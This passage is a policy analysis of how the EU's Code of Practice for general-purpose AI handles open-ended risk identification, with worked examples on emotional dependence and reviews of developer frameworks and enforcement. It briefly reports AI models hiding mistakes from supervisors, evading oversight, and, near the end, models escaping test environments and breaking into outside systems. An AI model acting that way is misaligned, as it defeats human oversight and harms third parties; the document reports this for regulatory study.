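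Hazard analysis has no such filter. An aircraft manufacturer must include engine fires in its analysis even if older aircraft caught fire too. Some safety rules do compare new systems with old ones, such as the principle in European transport regulation known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But engineers use that test to decide whether risks they have already analysed are acceptable. Under the Code, a signatory makes the comparison while it is still identifying risks, before it has to test the model for the danger or estimate the harm.

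Comparisons between models can also hide rising risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect when developers measure each model against its predecessor or a competitor's model. Each step looks small, so nobody notices how far the total risk has risen. Hacker and colleagues add that when better models appear, an older one may no longer count among the most advanced, even if people use it exactly as before.

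One rationale for the filter is that strict duties on the newest model will not remove a harm if an older model that anyone can download causes just as much of it. In that case, rules for products or platforms may work better. This argument is weaker for harms that depend on how many people use a model and how much they trust it.

### Can open-ended testing reveal new risks?

Signatories have to do the open-ended testing in Measure 3.2 only for risks they have already identified, so it doesn't make up for a weak search. It can reveal a new risk, but mostly by luck. A team testing a model for cyber offence might notice that it hides its mistakes from the person supervising it, which could matter for many other uses. The same team is unlikely to discover that people become emotionally dependent on the model, because cyber tests don't involve months of personal conversation with it. The Code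 makes it more likely that testers will specialise in this way, because the qualifications it suggests for them include a doctorate or three years' work relevant to the risk being tested.

If the testers find something, the signatory must take it into account in the next search. Between full assessments, signatories must also run lighter tests and, depending on the results, broaden or deepen the assessment. The glossary defines model evaluation as a technique for "all stages" of risk assessment, so a signatory may run open-ended tests on the model before compiling its list, but the Code does not require this.

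### Emotional dependence under Measure 2.1

Emotional dependence on chatbots, like flattery, is a risk to public mental health that a signatory would probably have to find through the search.

This risk would be hard to leave off the initial list, since even a basic literature review would find it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that therapy and companionship are among the prominent uses of generative AI, and that such use extends beyond companion apps. It also describes earlier research on a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to AI companions, lose touch with others and become lonelier. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, emotional dependence occurred alongside harm to relationships 25 times, the third-highest count of any category.

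The number and vulnerability of users would count here, as they did for flattery, and it is again hard to say whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

A developer could reasonably keep the risk. It might argue that only advanced models can sustain a convincing relationship for months, and also that people confide in a model that is good at many other things. On the second argument, the danger is greater because more people have more of these conversations, even if each one is no more harmful than before.

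A developer could also fairly drop emotional dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews studies of Replika, a companion app that long predates today's most capable models, and some of its users were already strongly dependent on it and struggled to disengage. Some people in the review reported both less loneliness and more problematic use, so the net effect on mental health is uncertain. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, a habit is not the same as emotional dependence, and three weeks is a short time to develop either.

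Improved safeguards give the developer a fairly weak reason to drop the risk of emotional dependence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, an update raised ChatGPT's compliance with OpenAI's rules on emotional dependence from 50% to 97% in the company's tests. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the model's August version with its October update. Two months of retraining the same model is evidence about safeguards, not about how the risk changes with capability. The Code's definition of "model" generally includes versions with few or no safety mitigations. A signatory should therefore ask how dependent people might become on the model without the safeguards, and count the safeguards later, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

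Either decision could therefore comply with Measure 2.1. The best argument for dropping the risk is that older chatbots also cause dependence, but that does not reduce the harm to people who are dependent on the new one.

### The same harm under STPA

STPA can cover this kind of harm. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies the method to AI ethics, defines a loss as anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, including a loss of fairness. Feakins and colleagues observe that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm as well as physical harm. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) adapts STPA to the psychological effects of autonomous vehicles on the people who interact with them.

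The following sketch assumes that a developer runs its own chatbot. A real analysis would have many more entries.

- **Loss:** a person suffers serious psychological harm.
- **Hazard:** a user gets nearly all their emotional support from the chatbot. Under worst-case conditions, such as a bereavement or a sudden change to the service, this could lead to the loss.
- **Controllers:** the product team trains, updates and withdraws the model. The chatbot and its safeguards steer the conversation. The user decides when to talk and for how long.
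- **Unsafe control action 1:** the chatbot does not encourage the user to seek support from other people when the user has come to rely on it.
- **Unsafe control action 2:** the product team changes or withdraws the model before dependent users have had time to adjust.

A loss scenario for the chatbot's omission might go as follows. The safeguards check each conversation separately, and every reply is kind and breaks no rule. The product team sees that the user talks to the chatbot for two hours every night and rates it highly, so it concludes that the user is happy. Then the user's father dies. The user has lost touch with friends, has nobody else to turn to, and becomes severely depressed.

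The product team's mistake is typical. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing or unclear feedback and an inaccurate picture of the system among the causes that STPA analysts commonly consider for human controllers. The scenario leads directly to two safety requirements. The safeguards must take account of patterns over weeks while suitably protecting privacy, and the product team must measure signs of dependence separately from satisfaction.

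It also exposes a possible gap in existing tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that emotional reliance would become part of the company's standard testing for future models. The test checks whether the model produces content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. A chatbot could pass it and still behave as it does in this scenario, because none of its replies breaks a rule.

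The product team's unsafe action is easier to overlook because the danger comes from a company decision rather than the model's behavior. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after the company abruptly changed or ended their relationship with the bot. A developer might also harm users while trying to protect them, if it discovered widespread dependence and hurriedly retrained or withdrew its model. The Code lists both steps among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. An STPA analysis would add a requirement to give users notice and support before either step.

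| | Measure 2.1 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Protected interests, including public mental health | Losses that the analysts agree to include |
| Examines | The sources and nature of the risk, including whether it is specific to the most advanced models | Commands and feedback between the company, the chatbot and the user |
| Produces | A decision on whether the risk is systemic | Unsafe actions, their causes and safety requirements |
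| Considers how far the harm could spread | Yes | Not as part of the method |
| Keeps a harm that older models also cause | Only if it is significantly greater in advanced models, on the reading Hacker and colleagues adopt | Yes |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the Code, because identification is only its first stage. A signatory that kept the risk on its list would have to write scenarios and model the pathways to harm, and the result could look much like the scenario above. But it would do this only after deciding that the risk was systemic. The Code therefore lets a developer discard a danger before working out how it would cause harm, whereas analysts using STPA work out the causes first. A developer that had dropped dependence from its list might never discover that withdrawing a model could be unsafe.

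STPA does not estimate how many people would become dependent, and the AI Office needs some idea of scale to decide which risks deserve its attention.

### Could the existing text require more?

Defenders of the Code can reply that its recitals rule out a lazy search. Signatories recognise that they should interpret the chapter in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. They also recognise the precautionary principle, especially where poor data prevent a complete assessment. Data on emotional dependence are that poor, so dropping the risk on the basis of one 21-day trial would be hard to reconcile with the principle.

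These principles do more to broaden the search than to remove the filter, because they cannot override the word "specific" in the Act's definition of systemic risk. For example, a signatory could take a precautionary view of the harm from dependence and still conclude that older chatbots cause just as much dependence.

The duty to use the "state of the art" is a stronger reply. Measure 2.1 does not contain the phrase, but the Framework as a whole must be state of the art and must describe the signatory's processes for risk assessment, which the glossary defines to include identification. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever developers of these models generally accept, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. A signatory therefore could not defend a few web searches by showing that its competitors did the same.

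The AI Office could use this duty to insist on a systematic method without changing the Code, but it would first have to decide which methods are state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events as an open problem and find existing techniques poor at capturing unknown risks. A signatory could therefore argue that no method is clearly state of the art yet. It could also cite a recital that allows a less advanced process if that process can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, although a superficial search could rarely do that.

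Ziosi and colleagues describe one candidate, "aspect-oriented hazard analysis", proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues. Analysts work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm. Others could repeat the analysis with the same taxonomy, so it would come much closer to meeting test 2. But a taxonomy can give a false impression of completeness, as Koessler and Schuett warned in 2023. Another objection is that a thorough analysis of a general-purpose model would be long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that language models could take over some of the repetitive work, though developers would need to check that work for hallucinations.

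Another proposal is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they commit to it. One framework received 7% because its testers looked for speculative problems within categories the company had already chosen. The assessment recommends a process for finding new kinds of risk and new ways known risks could arise, with a stated method, resources and expertise.

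Red teaming of this kind would fit easily into Measure 2.1, and it could reveal dangers that no literature review would contain. Testers who talked to a chatbot for long enough might well notice that it discouraged them from seeing their friends. But they would not discover the harm caused by withdrawing the chatbot, because that harm depends on what the company does after the test ends.

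## What have developers identified beyond the named risks?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published documents describing the severe risks they assess, and none reports a new kind of risk found through the Code's open-ended search. All four companies name the Code's four specified systemic risks, though some have barely begun to assess harmful manipulation. The main other risk they track is AI that automates AI research, which they were already working on before the Code was final.

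### What the published frameworks cover

Developers were writing documents of this kind before any law required them. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published examples. The newer versions also serve as compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), from February, applies to models covered by EU, California or New York rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

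Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic (2026) described the contents of both in July.

| Company and date | The four specified risks | Further risk with its own threshold | How the company says it looks for risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All four, with sabotage by AI alongside loss of control | Automated research and development, in the voluntary policy | Expert consultation, red teaming, research on emerging risks, and lessons from how people use its models |
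| Google, April 2026 | All four, with loss of control under "ML R&D and misalignment" | Acceleration and automation of AI research | Analysis of "a wide range of risks", using internal taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | All four, but no thresholds yet for loss of control or manipulation | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Open-ended red teaming, horizon scanning, expert advice, literature reviews and incident monitoring |
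| OpenAI, May 2026 | All four, but no published tiers for manipulation | None; self-improvement comes under loss of control | Internal research, with advice from academics, other experts, industry bodies and governments |

The Code requires companies to assess manipulation and California requires publication, so a company that writes one document for both laws also shows the public something about how it handles manipulation.

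OpenAI has also combined the two lists of risks. It classifies the autonomous crimes that SB 53 lists, such as extortion and theft, under the Code's loss of control category.

A company can name a risk but assess only part of it. OpenAI's higher CBRN tiers describe biological and chemical threats but not nuclear or radiological ones. OpenAI explains that much of the relevant nuclear information is classified, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. This is a sensible reason to prioritise biology, but a comparison that only records whether each company covers "CBRN" can hide such omissions.

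### Automated AI research

The Code's drafters included automated AI research under loss of control because they did not consider a capability a risk in itself. Google's and Microsoft's thresholds go further because they can apply even when people remain fully in control.

Google has two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google is concerned that society may become less able to manage AI risks of every kind. It sets thresholds for these capabilities even though it calls them a "cross-cutting risk factor", which is close to the drafters' view.

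Microsoft gives its top rating for autonomy to any model that could automate all of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers automated research in "key domains such as AI development", so it extends beyond AI.

AI self-improvement is the best example of a severe risk that developers identified without being legally required to. The Code's open-ended search for risks did not prompt this, because OpenAI was already tracking AI self-improvement in April 2025, three months before the Code was final. Microsoft's change log does not list advanced autonomy among the additions of February 2026, so it was presumably in the original version a year earlier. Developers are also unusually well placed to notice this danger because it concerns their own work, so their success here is weak evidence that they would notice a harm to lonely users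 or job applicants.

The categories that companies have added since July 2025 all appear on the Code's list:

- Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control, in an update that its change log links to the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.
- Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attribute it to the company's earlier research and do not mention the Code.
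- Anthropic added harmful manipulation to the description of its compliance framework. The category is missing from Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published that December, but appears in the July 2026 description.

Microsoft's case is the clearest because the company gives its reason. Google may well have acted independently. Anthropic's December announcement was about a California law that does not cover manipulation, so the company could have been assessing manipulation risk for the EU without mentioning it in the announcement.

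Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. The levels should help Google find some problems earlier, but only within risks it already tracked.

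### How the list brought persuasion back

OpenAI offers a good test of the compulsory list because it had recently stopped tracking one of the four risks, persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version of 15 April, tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead deal with persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

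A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025), thought this reasonable. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and that a company could deal with malicious uses through its terms of service.

The Code then made harmful manipulation a mandatory risk category, and OpenAI's 2026 document lists it as a systemic risk. The definition mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

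OpenAI's treatment of manipulation has changed much less than its list of risks. The document has a table of three tiers for each of the other named risks, but for manipulation it has a short paragraph calling the approach "exploratory". OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and that its approach to assessing manipulation is still at an early stage. It believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, which is close to its position in April 2025.

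The Code requires both estimates and measurable tiers for manipulation. The full Framework may contain a manipulation tier, since the public version refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. Summarising is less likely to explain the missing estimates, because OpenAI is describing its current practice. Based on that description, its assessment of manipulation in May 2026 did not meet the Code's requirements.

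OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. Suppose a government uses a model to write ten thousand mild, plausible posts about an election. Testing individual answers would reveal little wrong, but an investigator who could see the accounts behind the posts might spot the campaign quickly. However, a company cannot use monitoring to decide whether to release a model, and the Code requires it to judge the risk before release.

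Some testing before release is possible. Google DeepMind (2026) has run studies comparing people's attitudes and behaviour after interacting with a model under explicit steering, under non-explicit steering, or with no AI involved. It bases tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on these evaluations. Such experiments cannot reproduce a national election campaign, but they can show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, and a company could at least use that result when it sets a tier.

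Google's manipulation threshold is also exploratory, and it covers only deliberate misuse on a scale that causes severe harm. Microsoft has no manipulation threshold yet. It normally assesses a model in detail only if the model does well on benchmarks of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Persuasion is not one of the six, so a model that was unusually persuasive but otherwise ordinary could miss the detailed assessment. Microsoft intends to replace this screening with more direct tests as the science matures. Anthropic describes a tiered system for the risks in its compliance framework, which now include manipulation.

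The list therefore influenced which risks companies acknowledge. Within a year of the final text, all four companies had included manipulation in their public documents, even one that had removed persuasion from its main safety framework. The list has done less to produce assessment methods, and most of the work on assessing manipulation remains to be done.

### Risks that companies study elsewhere

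The companies look at many more harms than their frameworks cover. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity as "other domains", and researches the emotional effects of AI. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard testing for new models, but its 2026 governance document does not mention the subject. Google reported under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it maintains a taxonomy of risks that includes privacy, transparency and accountability. Staff use it to work out which risks matter for a particular launch.

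The companies have considered emotional dependence and child abuse, and deal with them under other programmes. It is harder to tell how they decide which risks belong in the framework.

Microsoft is the most explicit about how it handles new risks. Its staff assess the severity and likelihood of any new risk they find. The risk enters the company's framework if it threatens national security or public safety on a large scale, and otherwise goes to its general AI governance programme. This criterion is narrower than the Code's, which also covers risks to fundamental rights. For example, a model that unfairly rejected millions of job applicants would seriously affect fundamental rights but might not endanger anyone's safety.

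OpenAI screens risks for "severe harm" and gives SB 53's threshold for deaths or damage from a single incident as an example. Harms that don't meet that threshold can also count, since OpenAI's list includes election interference, which need not kill anyone. Still, the company's general definition of systemic risk does not mention fundamental rights, so a team using it to search for risks would probably pay little attention to those rights.

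Microsoft argues in its defence that harms such as bias depend heavily on where and how people use a model, and that laws and norms differ between countries. It passes information about these harms to the customers who build products on its models. This is a fair division of labour for recruitment software, because the employer knows what the job requires and which law applies. The argument is less convincing for emotional dependence on a chatbot that the developer runs itself.

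Placing a harm outside the framework also affects what the company must do about it. Under the Code, an unacceptable systemic risk can stop a release, and SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. A separate child safety programme may be stricter than either in practice, but neither rule gives outsiders a way to hold the company to that programme. None of the four companies lists non-consensual intimate images, which Grok produced in large numbers, as a separate systemic risk.

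### How independent researchers rate the coverage

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, as well as its governance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

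These scores are low, but the scale is demanding, and a young industry would be expected to score poorly against the practices of an older one. Each score also combines all four subjects, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't measure how well it searches for new risks. The study also predates the 2026 documents in the table above, some of which cover risk identification in more detail than their predecessors did.

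In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) listed four categories of things an independent auditor of an AI company should examine, and compared the list with company policies and the two legal regimes. They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm.

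| Category | Company policies | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial |

"Emergent social phenomena" are harms that develop as people interact with AI systems, without misuse or an obvious malfunction. Brundage and colleagues' examples are emotional dependence, psychosis that AI causes or makes possible, and help with self-harm. This is the only category that the Code does not fully cover and the only one that SB 53 omits entirely.

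Checking the list against real incidents makes it more informative than one based on opinion alone. But an incident database mostly contains harms that people have noticed and reported, so it cannot show that the categories would cover a new kind of harm. The researchers also deliberately leave out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The grades are coarse because a single column covers the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A "partial" could mean that every company does a little or that one does a lot. The Code's "full" marks are also generous if they refer to what signatories must assess, since a signatory can drop unintended behaviour that it considers not specific to the most advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, is among the paper's many authors, although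 according to the paper not every author endorses every claim.

### What the public cannot see

Developers' published descriptions of how they search for risks vary in quality. Google's process follows the Code's sequence quite closely. Staff identify potential risks, analyse their characteristics, and decide which could be significant or severe. Google also promises to keep looking for further areas of risk. Microsoft describes its methods more concretely. They include open-ended red teaming and horizon scanning, which could reveal dangers that a literature review would miss.

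OpenAI mostly describes whom it consults. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarised the company's earlier process as internal research and signals, with feedback where appropriate from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. The 2026 document describes almost the same process, adding only the European Commission to the list of advisers, so it gives little evidence that the Code changed how OpenAI searches for risks.

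None of these descriptions would allow an outsider to repeat the search, and none lists the risks that the company considered and rejected. Companies could publish such a list. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might follow the Code. In the August version, the developer commits to publishing "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them" in its model cards. METR does not present the example as ideal or as certain to comply with the Code. But even one sentence with this information would let readers see whether a company had considered emotional dependence and why it had set the risk aside.

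The confidential Model Reports may already contain such reasons, but even a published summary of a report could leave them out. OpenAI treats its Model Reports as separate from the system cards it publishes, though the cards contain details of the same assessments.

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company searched and found nothing, found a risk and rejected it, or reported a fifth systemic risk in private. As of May 2026, OpenAI is unlikely to have reported a fifth, because a signatory's Framework has to explain how it decides whether systemic risks are acceptable, and the public summary of OpenAI's Framework has only the four categories. The summary does not show whether OpenAI found nothing or found a risk and rejected it.

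## Can regulators tell whether the open-ended search was done?

The AI Office can tell whether a signatory searched for risks beyond the four named risks, because the Model Report has to describe the search. Judging whether the search was any good is much harder. California regulators have no comparable search to check, because SB 53 does not require one. Since the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, it has used them mainly to ask companies questions, and none of those it has publicly described is directly about how they look for new risks.

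### What the AI Office sees and can do

The AI Office gets most of its information about a developer's search for risks from the developer. A signatory sends the office its Model Report before releasing a model and reports serious incidents afterwards. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, gives deadlines of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has not committed to sending Model Reports, so the AI Office may have to ask it how it looks for risks.

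Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026) explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores the second. The Commission can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

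Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls at a press briefing on 11 September. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised that possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents.

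The AI Office can also hear about problems through a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a whistleblower tool, all of which it has opened, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for checking a developer's search for risks, because an employee may know that colleagues discussed a danger and dropped it, which no test of the finished model would reveal.

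A missed risk may take years to cause visible harm, so time limits on fines matter too. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft EU rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Could either regulator penalise a missed risk?

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot, many users become emotionally dependent on it, and the developer never treated such dependence as a systemic risk. Whether a regulator could penalise the developer depends on what the developer did beforehand.

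| What the developer did | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| Did not search for other risks | Could impose a fine under Article 55, unless the developer had assessed systemic risks adequately in some other way | No penalty, because there is no duty to search |
| Gave the regulator a false account of its search | Could impose a fine for misleading information | Could seek a penalty if the statement was about catastrophic risk or compliance with the frontier AI framework |
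| Considered dependence and rejected it for poor reasons | Could impose a fine if it showed that dependence was a systemic risk and that the developer was at least negligent | No penalty |
| Searched carefully and missed it | Probably no fine, but it could ask for safeguards | No penalty |

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach of the AI Act. A breach of the Code isn't enough, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission therefore has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, not just that harm occurred. That is difficult because Measure 2.1 is vague. If the measure required a HAZOP, the Commission could ask to see one. Because it doesn't, the Commission would have to rely on the more general duty to be state of the art.

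Article 55 helps the Commission by requiring developers to assess "possible" systemic risks, so a failure to assess one can be a breach before anyone is hurt.

A developer that considered dependence and rejected it would probably argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and the Commission would have to rebut that argument before the quality of the search mattered. A false answer is much easier to penalise. If a company falsely told the AI Office that it had consulted psychologists, the Commission would only have to prove that the consultation never took place.

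The Commission can also act without showing that anyone was at fault. If its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer for safeguards and fine it for not complying. This applies even if the developer had not identified the risk, and the risk need not be one of the four named risks. But the Commission has to suspect a risk before it can test for it, and emotional dependence may take months to develop.

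In California, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own frontier AI framework. False statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them.

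But these summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could leave out emotional dependence and still comply fully. California might be able to act only if a developer promised a wider search in its frontier AI framework and then skipped it. SB 53 also gives neither office the power to evaluate a model, so California could not test for the risk itself.

### What the AI Office has asked

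The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Those questions may have covered the search for risks, since Article 55 requires developers to assess risks.

The questions the Commission has described publicly are about other topics. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the EU wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The answers could help regulators judge a search, because monitoring and outside evaluators can both reveal new dangers. But a company could answer all of these questions without revealing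 which risks it had considered and rejected.

It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. A Reuters story published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), puts the number at more than 30, but Euractiv gives that figure for companies asked about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the safety requests to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. She also confirmed that it had sent requests to Chinese AI companies, the largest of which have not signed the Code.

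The AI Office has few people for this work. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Agence Europe). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. If the Code's drafters were right that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, the unit has between two and seven people per company. That is enough to read Model Reports closely, but probably not to repeat many of the searches, especially when the same people also have to evaluate models and follow up on incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026) noted criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

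### Guidance on the search

Official guidance on what a good search looks like could make the search easier to check. The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, could develop such guidance. In March 2026 it discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation and forecasts for the specified risks. Both topics concern work that signatories do after identifying a risk.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, was a little more relevant. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained how studying the use of a released model can contribute to systemic risk assessment. Signatories must also use such information in their search for risks, so better monitoring should improve that search. For instance, a company that noticed users talking to its chatbot for hours every night would have reason to add emotional dependence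 to its list of risks. CADE does not mention any discussion of how to compile that list or when a signatory may remove a risk from it.

The July meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer take more risk if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses affect whether a developer accepts a risk it has already found.

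In October 2026, the European Commission published a more detailed kind of guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives signatories a checklist. A similar report on Commitment 2 could do much to give signatories a search method that others could repeat, but none appears to be public.

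Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were also advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. This advice is about testing, which normally comes after risk identification.

The AI Office is free to go further. It may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts and will review the text at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But it has to consider how signatories will react, because a company that finds new guidance too demanding can withdraw from the Code at any time and try to show compliance by other means.

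### Grok and Hugging Face

Two events give a rough idea of how the EU responds to a harm outside the four specified risks and to one within them.

In 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and the images spread on X. Non-consensual intimate images are among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so xAI, as a signatory, must consider them in its search but does not have to treat them as a systemic risk.

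The Commission responded under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess their own systemic risks. In January 2026 it opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok on its platform in the EU.

Legislators then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudification" apps and similar AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the change.

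The ban deals with this harm better than the Code could, because the ban also covers apps built on small, old models, which don't pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. But the ban came after the harm, while an open-ended search is meant to find a danger before release.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Stan reported. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both cases fit the specified risks of loss of control and cyber offence. The European Commission used the term "loss of control" when it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss such incidents.

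The Commission has used the AI Act in this case. The two companies first supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The further questions Uuk reported in November covered how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

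On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission's question about changes in risk assessment is the closest it has publicly come to asking about the search. A serious incident can require a signatory to repeat its search, so to answer fully, the company would have to say whether it had searched again for other risks as well as repairing its test environment.

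Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on these incidents, because both occurred during testing and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing and using it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have little power over a model during testing, when its developer knows least about it.

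The two events are weak evidence that the AI Office pursues the four specified risks and leaves everything else to other laws. The Commission could not yet enforce Article 55 in January 2026, so it could not have used the article to fine xAI. The Digital Services Act was also an obvious choice for X, which is a very large platform, but that law has little to do with a test environment. And Grok's image generator may not have been a model with systemic risk.

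The Grok case shows that a harm missing from the Code's compulsory list can still be serious enough for the EU to ban the systems that produce it. It does not show how well xAI searched for risks, because the company may have missed the danger or considered it and set it aside.

The Hugging Face case is even weaker evidence about open-ended identification, because OpenAI had to assess loss of control and cyber offence whether or not it searched for other risks. It is better evidence of the limits of a list, since a developer can assess loss of control thoroughly in its public products and still pay too little attention to its own test environment. An STPA team would have a better chance of noticing that gap, because its diagram of who controls what would include the testers and the test environment.

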